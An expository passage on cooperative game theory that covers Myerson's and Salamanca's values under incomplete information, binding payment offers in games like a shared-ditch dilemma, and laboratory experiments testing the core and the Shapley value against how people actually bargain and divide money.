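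Myerson's *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (1984) uses virtual utility to extend Shapley's 1969 method. The theorist assigns a weight to each type of each player and to each temptation to lie, then treats the resulting virtual utility as transferable. Each coalition chooses a plan to carry out if the others refuse to cooperate, picking the one with the largest total virtual utility. These totals define a game with transferable utility, and its Shapley value gives each type a share, which the theorist converts back into real utility. The solution is a plan for all the players that delivers these utilities and is efficient among the plans that give nobody a reason to lie.

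The difficulty with Roth's example also arises for Myerson's value. *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca 2018) constructs a game in which two uninformed players could ignore an informed third player and share a good deal between themselves, yet Myerson's value gives the third player a considerable payoff. Salamanca's alternative extends Harsanyi's solution by requiring equal average gains in virtual utility within every coalition, not only among all the players.

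Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, compares the two in a version of Roth's game where only player 1 knows whether times are good or bad. In good times, which have a probability of 80%, the deals are the same as before. In bad times each deal is worth 80 in total, so players 1 and 2 get 40 each from theirs, and player 3 can give a partner only 4. The average payoffs are:

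| Rule | Player 1 in good times | Player 1 in bad times | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's value, no side payments | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32 | 32 |
| Harsanyi-type value, no side payments | 47.0 | 37.4 | 45.1 | 5.9 |
| Either value, with side payments | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32 | 32 |

Side payments remove the disagreement because player 3 can pay a partner half of what their deal earns. Players 1 and 2 then have no reason to prefer each other, so equal treatment makes sense. Salamanca proves that the two values are always equal when side payments are possible and no group's payoffs depend on what outsiders do, even if the need to keep people honest restricts the payments.

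He also proves a conjecture of Kalai and Kalai about two players whose private facts everyone can check afterwards. For these players, Myerson's value and the Kalais' coco value give the same payoffs when averaged over what the players might know, as in the example of the hot-dog seller with a weather forecast. Unlike the coco value, Myerson's also covers facts that nobody can check. A weakness of Salamanca's extension of Harsanyi's solution is that it doesn't exist for some games without side payments.

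### When an offer of payment is itself a move

Cooperative theorists assume that players agree on payments together. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie instead let each player make binding offers alone, before the game begins, to pay others depending on what everyone does. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

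Suppose two farmers share a ditch, and each can clear half of it at a cost of 5. Clearing one half is worth 4 to each farmer, and clearing both is worth 7 to each.

| | Second clears | Second does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First clears | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| First does nothing | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without payments, neither farmer clears anything. An obvious solution is for each to promise to pay the other 2 for clearing. A farmer who does nothing while the other clears then gets 4 − 2 = 2, the same as if both clear, so both are willing to clear and the total is 4.

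But the first farmer can gain by changing his offer. He promises to return anything the second pays him, and to pay the second a little over 1 if the second clears his half of the ditch and the first does not. The first is then better off not clearing. He gets almost 3 instead of 2 if the second clears, and 0 instead of −1 if the second doesn't. The second expects this and clears, because −1 plus a payment of just over 1 is better than 0. Half the ditch stays blocked, and the second farmer ends up with almost nothing.

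The second farmer can do the same, and it works against any offer, because either farmer can always promise to hand back what the other pays. Neither would settle for offers that gave him much less than 3, but together they can earn at most 4. No pair of definite offers is stable, so the farmers cannot count on their offers to get the whole ditch cleared. They could avoid the problem with a single contract that takes effect only if both sign it, provided that neither can make further offers afterwards.

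Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, assume that the players sign a contract together, but that a court can see only the outcomes, so it can enforce only payments that depend on them. If anyone who departs from a plan must hand over a large sum, almost any plan becomes an equilibrium, although nobody ever makes the payment. To prevent this, they allow payments only for outcomes that sometimes occur in equilibrium, on the grounds that people are more likely to believe in payments they have seen. They also require that the players end up at least as well off as before, and that the payments need no outside money on average.

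A promise to pay another player if certain actions are taken can make a large difference. In one example, an employer pays half of two workers' total output to whichever of them produces more. The stronger worker produces 80 with low effort and 120 with high effort, while the weaker produces 0 with low effort and 82 with high effort. High effort costs each worker 30. In equilibrium both vary their effort at random, and the stronger worker gets about 35 on average while the weaker gets 0. If the stronger worker promises the weaker one 33 whenever both work hard, both always do so. The stronger then gets 38 and the weaker gets 3, and average output rises from about 115 to 202.

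The ditch is harder. Dubey and Sahi study prisoner's dilemmas like this one with one kind of payment, from a player who does nothing to a player who cooperates alone. For the two farmers, their formula gives a payment of 2 from the first to the second when only the second clears. In the best equilibrium, the second always clears and the first clears a third of the time. The first is indifferent because he gets 2 whether or not he clears. The second gets 1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest, an average of 1.33, and he would average the same by doing nothing. Together they average 3.33, compared with 0 without payments and 4 if both always cleared. Other equilibria are possible with a payment of exactly 2, but a slightly larger payment leaves only one, with nearly the same payoffs as the best equilibrium.

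The farmer who makes the payment does better than the one who receives it, so both would like to be the one who pays. Dubey and Sahi suggest drawing lots for the roles, with both players seeing the result before they choose what to do. Each farmer's expected payoff before the draw is then about 1.67.

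## How the predictions compare with what people do

In the game where player 1 can win a prize with either of two others, the core gives player 1 everything, the Shapley value gives two-thirds, and an equal split gives a third. Since the 1950s, experimenters have had people play games like this in laboratories. They tell the players what each coalition is worth, let them bargain, usually over real money, and compare the agreements with the theory's predictions.

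### The first experiment

Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering ran the first of these studies at the RAND Corporation and published it in 1954. Eight people played a series of games in changing groups. They earned money in proportion to their payoffs, according to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993). In the four-person games, they had ten minutes to form coalitions and agree on payments, and an umpire held them to the agreements they reported.

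In one four-player game, a player alone earned nothing, and any three players or all four together could earn 100. Players 1 and 2 could earn 75, as could 2 and 3. Players 1 and 3 could earn 50, as could 2 and 4, and the other two pairs could earn 25. The core is empty because giving every group of three at least 100 would take about 133, and the four players have only 100 to share.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
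|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 33.3 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Average over 16 plays | 24 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 15 |

The average is much closer to the value than to an equal split, but no single agreement looked like the value. In 13 of the 16 plays, three players formed a coalition and left the fourth with nothing, and the losing player varied from play to play. This fits the idea of the value as an average over possible outcomes.

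The experimenters also presented some games in two forms that the theory treats as identical, by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each player. In a game where all four players had equal prospects, their average payoffs ranged from 21 to 29 in the original form and from 16 to 38 in the altered one. Players seem to have favored the coalitions with the largest totals, even when other coalitions offered their members the same gain. Each form was played only eight times, so the difference could be due to chance.

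The first two players to make a deal tended to split the money evenly and then tried to keep a larger share from anyone who joined later. Talkative people got into more coalitions. In the seven-person game, where the experimenters described the play as "simply explosions of coalition formations", people joined only with their neighbours at the table.

Kalisch and his colleagues advised later experimenters not to keep the same group together, because players treat a run of games as one long game. They also advised against symmetric games, in which players tend to agree on equal shares. Roth takes the second warning to mean that players may care about fairness in ways that an experimenter's payments cannot control. In 1957, Thomas Schelling suggested another reason for equal shares. People who need to agree quickly look for an obvious answer, and an equal split is often the most obvious one.

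### One player the others need

A game with an indispensable player is a sharper test because the core, the Shapley value and the equal split are far apart. In *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (Murnighan and Roth, 1977), groups of three bargained under six conditions that differed in how much the players knew and whether they could communicate. The indispensable player's payoff depended largely on the condition. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study's results over all six conditions were close to the Shapley value, although players often leaned towards an equal split.

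Each coalition's worth was the same in all six conditions, so any solution calculated from the characteristic function alone predicts the same division in each. The players' actual divisions differed between conditions. The value matched the average division across all six, but a different mix of conditions would have given a different average.

Murnighan and Roth ran a similar game in 1978 with groups of 7 to 12. The indispensable player received considerably more than in the three-person game, but the exact size of the group made little difference. The Shapley value predicts this pattern. If the indispensable player needs only one partner to win the prize, they add the whole prize unless they join first, so their share with n players is 1 − 1/n. This gives 67% with three players, 86% with seven and 92% with twelve. The core predicts 100% in every group.

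### Who can talk to whom

In the 300 game, the Myerson value gives a player 200 if the other two are connected only through that player, and 100 if all three are linked to each other. Gary Bolton, Kalyan Chatterjee and Kathleen McGinn tested how communication channels affect three-person bargaining in a 2003 experiment. Chessa and colleagues report that players with weak alternatives did better when communication was restricted, especially if the others had to communicate through them. Players with strong alternatives did better when communication was public, because the others then had to bid against each other.

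Being in the middle helps a player, as the Myerson value predicts. The effect of publicity is harder to fit into the model, because a communication graph shows who can deal with whom but not who can overhear an offer. Two negotiations with the same links could go differently if only one is private.

### Gloves and votes

The core's prediction for a market depends on people finding the partners with whom they can do best. In *Humans and the core partition*, Collins and Etemadidavan (2022) had people play two versions of the glove game in an interactive computer simulation. Players ended up in core coalitions, meaning groups that nobody would gain by leaving, in about 42% of the 62 games. This figure measures whether people formed the right groups, not whether scarce gloves sold at the price the core predicts. Collins and Etemadidavan also caution that a game's outcome involves more than whether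 the player found a core coalition.

The core has done better in experiments without side payments. In *An Experimental Test of the Core*, Ordeshook, Winer and colleagues had groups choose a policy by majority vote from points on a plane. Each person earned more money the closer the chosen policy was to their own ideal point, but they could not make or negotiate side payments. The researchers ran five games with five people each and twelve with three, and the results strongly supported the core where it existed.

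This contrast matches the voting example from Kaneko and Wooders, where allowing payments emptied the core of a vote that was stable without them. The contrast may also arise simply because people who can transfer money can always share it equally, and many do, while an equal division of the earnings may not be available to people who can only choose a policy.

### Why the largest player gets left out

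In the game 5(4-3-2), three players hold 4, 3 and 2 units of a resource, and a coalition needs 5 units to win. Any two players have enough, so the game differs from the 300 game only in the number of units each player holds. The core is empty, and the Shapley value gives each player a third of the payoff.

People nevertheless respond to the labels. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, confirmed an older finding that the bargainers with the most resources are often left out of coalitions. They found the effect in a psychology laboratory and on two websites that recruit paid participants. It arises because people believe that players should be paid in proportion to what they bring. Strong players ask for more, so weak players expect them to be expensive partners and turn to each other from the start.

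*Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 726 people recruited online played this game in groups of three. They acted as transport companies of different sizes, negotiated in real time, and earned between £2.50 and £5.00. People who were better at seeing others' points of view were more successful, but prompting people to do so did not have the same effect. The characteristic function does not include the companies' sizes or the players' social skills.

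### Letting another player divide the money

In the experiments above, the players had to agree on a division. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, proposed a different model, in which players cooperate by accepting one another as agents. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, tested it with people. Groups of three played 40 rounds, and the pairs had different worths, which made some players stronger than others. In each round, the procedure selected one player, who divided the coalition's money among all its members.

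De Clippel and Rozen (2020) report in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* that the selected player either took the most or split the money equally. The division therefore differed from every standard cooperative solution whenever the selected player was not the strongest. When one player's demands became more aggressive, the others' did too.

According to Chessa and colleagues, the experiment showed that efficiency depends on people's willingness to let someone else decide. The experiment is less useful for judging the core or the value because, over 40 rounds with the same partners, players can punish greed, build a reputation or take everything in the last round, as Kalisch and his colleagues had warned in 1954. In 2019, Shinoda and Funaki kept the same coalition worths but changed the bargaining procedure. The three players then rarely all cooperated, though they did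 so more often when given a chat window.

### Two procedures that should give the Shapley value

Theorists have designed bargaining procedures in which self-interested players should receive the Shapley value on average. Chessa and colleagues compared two of them in an experiment with 176 students at Osaka University.

The offer procedure is Hart and Mas-Colell's, in the version where a proposer always leaves with what they could earn alone if anyone refuses the offer. In the demand procedure, which comes from Eyal Winter, players take turns announcing how much they want for joining a coalition, and a player whose demand fits with earlier ones can form a coalition at once.

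Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 20, 20 and 30 alone. Together, players 1 and 2 can earn 45, players 1 and 3 55, players 2 and 3 60, and all three 100. Player 1 goes first.

- Under the offer procedure, if player 1's proposal fails, players 2 and 3 will share 60 and can expect 25 and 35. Player 1 offers them exactly that and keeps 40.
- Under the demand procedure, suppose player 2 speaks second and player 3 last. Player 3 can claim 30, the amount available alone. Player 2 claims the rest of the 60 that those two could earn, which is 30, and player 1 claims the remaining 40.

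Averaged over who goes first and in what order, both procedures give the Shapley value, about (28.3, 30.8, 40.8).

Eighty students used the offer procedure and 96 used the demand procedure. They played four four-person games twice each, in groups that changed every time, and were paid for two rounds chosen at random. All the games were convex, so the core was not empty and all four players had good reason to cooperate.

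All four players cooperated in 61.9% of cases under the offer procedure and in 40.1% under the demand procedure. In a game where one player added nothing, the researchers also counted cooperation among the other three. Under the demand procedure, players often closed a deal in a smaller group before the fourth had spoken. Groups also earned a larger share of the available money under the offer procedure, although the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four games individually.

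When all four players cooperated, payoffs were closer to the Shapley value under the demand procedure. This advantage is hard to interpret because all four cooperated in only 40% of cases, and those groups may have differed from the rest. Even in these favourable games, neither procedure reliably produced the outcome the theory predicts.

The theory also predicts that going first matters much more in some procedures than in others. Guillaume Fréchette and his colleagues tested this for voting games in 2005. Players who moved first had some advantage whether they made offers or demands, but the difference between the two procedures was much smaller than predicted.

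### How outsiders would divide the money

De Clippel and Rozen removed bargaining by asking observers with no stake in the result to divide money among three other people. The observers knew only what each pair and the whole group could earn.

The experimenters ran three versions of the study at Brown University. In the quiz version, 89 observers divided money that three participants had earned by answering trivia questions. In the second version, with 112 observers, the experimenters assigned the same worths at random. In both versions, the three recipients received what one randomly chosen observer had decided in one randomly chosen round. In the third version, 85 observers read about three imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio, and nobody received the money.

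Each observer judged seven games. One was the game with an indispensable player, and another included a dummy player, who adds nothing to any group. The table shows how observers divided the total on average, after De Clippel and Rozen dropped 12 who had divided money unequally even in a fully symmetric game.

| Division | Indispensable player | Dummy player |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 0% |
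| Equal split | 33% | 33% |
| Observers, quiz | 44% | 19% |
| Observers, random worths | 46% | 22% |
| Observers, musicians | 54% | 16% |

The observers took each person's contribution into account, but they also gave the dummy player a substantial share. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value describes their average choices well in all the games. The weight on the Shapley value was about 37% in the first two versions and 61% for the musicians.

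The axioms can account for this mixture. Symmetric players received similar amounts, and the payments were also close to additive. For example, the experimenters took the indispensable-player game and added $30 to the worth of all three players together, without changing the worth of any pair. If people split the extra $30 equally, additivity requires each player's payment to rise by $10. In the quiz version, the average payments rose by $10.01, $10.15 and $9.84. De Clippel and Rozen prove that in three-player games where nobody can earn anything alone, a rule that is efficient, symmetric and additive must combine the Shapley value and the equal split with fixed weights. The dummy axiom normally forces all the weight onto the Shapley value, but the observers rejected that axiom.

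If the three musicians earn $900 together and the pairs could earn $800, $600 and $400, the Shapley value is (400, 300, 200) and the only division in the core is (500, 300, 100). The observers' average division was (374, 296, 231).

The observers' own pay did not depend on their decisions, and in the musicians' version nobody's pay did. Roth recounts Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman's 1942 argument that answers to hypothetical questions are worthless because people do not know how they would act. This objection has some force for the musicians' version, but the other two versions led to the same kind of mixture when real people received the money. The weights could differ because the story made it clearer why some combinations of people are worth more.

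The result may not extend to games where people can earn something alone. Two experiments with 75 and 74 people recruited online varied those solo earnings. Participants based their divisions mostly on what each person could earn alone, in ways largely unrelated to the Shapley value, and their choices were not additive.

### What a failed prediction shows

Experimenters state the worth of each coalition, so these studies do not test how well a modeller can estimate it. A firm or a town would have to make those estimates first, and a dispute over them could matter more than the choice between the core and the value.

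When the stakes are a few dollars, nobody becomes noticeably richer or poorer during the game, so the model can reasonably ignore income effects. But it also assumes that each player cares only about their own money. Suppose that in the game with an indispensable player and a prize of 100, the other two would each rather have nothing than accept less than 20. They then stop undercutting each other at 20, and player 1 gets 80. The core wrongly predicts 100 for player 1 if payoffs are measured in money, but it predicts 80 if the modeller includes the players' real preferences.

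The experiment alone cannot show whether a player accepts an equal split out of concern for fairness, out of fear that the others will refuse anything else, or to finish quickly. Generosity also costs little when the stakes are low, so three companies dividing millions might agree on divisions closer to the core than students dividing $40 would.

The theory also assumes that groups negotiate effectively. Murnighan and Roth found that what players know and whether they can talk matter a great deal, and a ten-minute limit or a fixed order of speaking may prevent a group from finding its best agreement. If the result of such an experiment falls outside the core, it is evidence against the core as a forecast for those conditions, but only weak evidence about what the same people would agree to after weeks of open talks.

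Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it was meant as a standard for what each person deserves, not as a forecast, so an arbitrator may reasonably recommend it even if most people would choose something else. A survey cannot show that a standard of fairness is wrong, but the reply is weaker as a reason to recommend the value in practice. De Clippel and Rozen asked people to make the kind of judgment an arbitrator makes, and the average observer moved only part of the way from an equal split to the Shapley value. An arbitrator who needs the parties' consent has to explain why a dummy player should get nothing, because many people find that harsh.

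The reply does not apply to the bargaining procedures of Winter or of Hart and Mas-Colell, where the value is a prediction of what self-interested people will get on average. That prediction depends on the full coalition forming, and in Osaka many groups failed to form it under each procedure.
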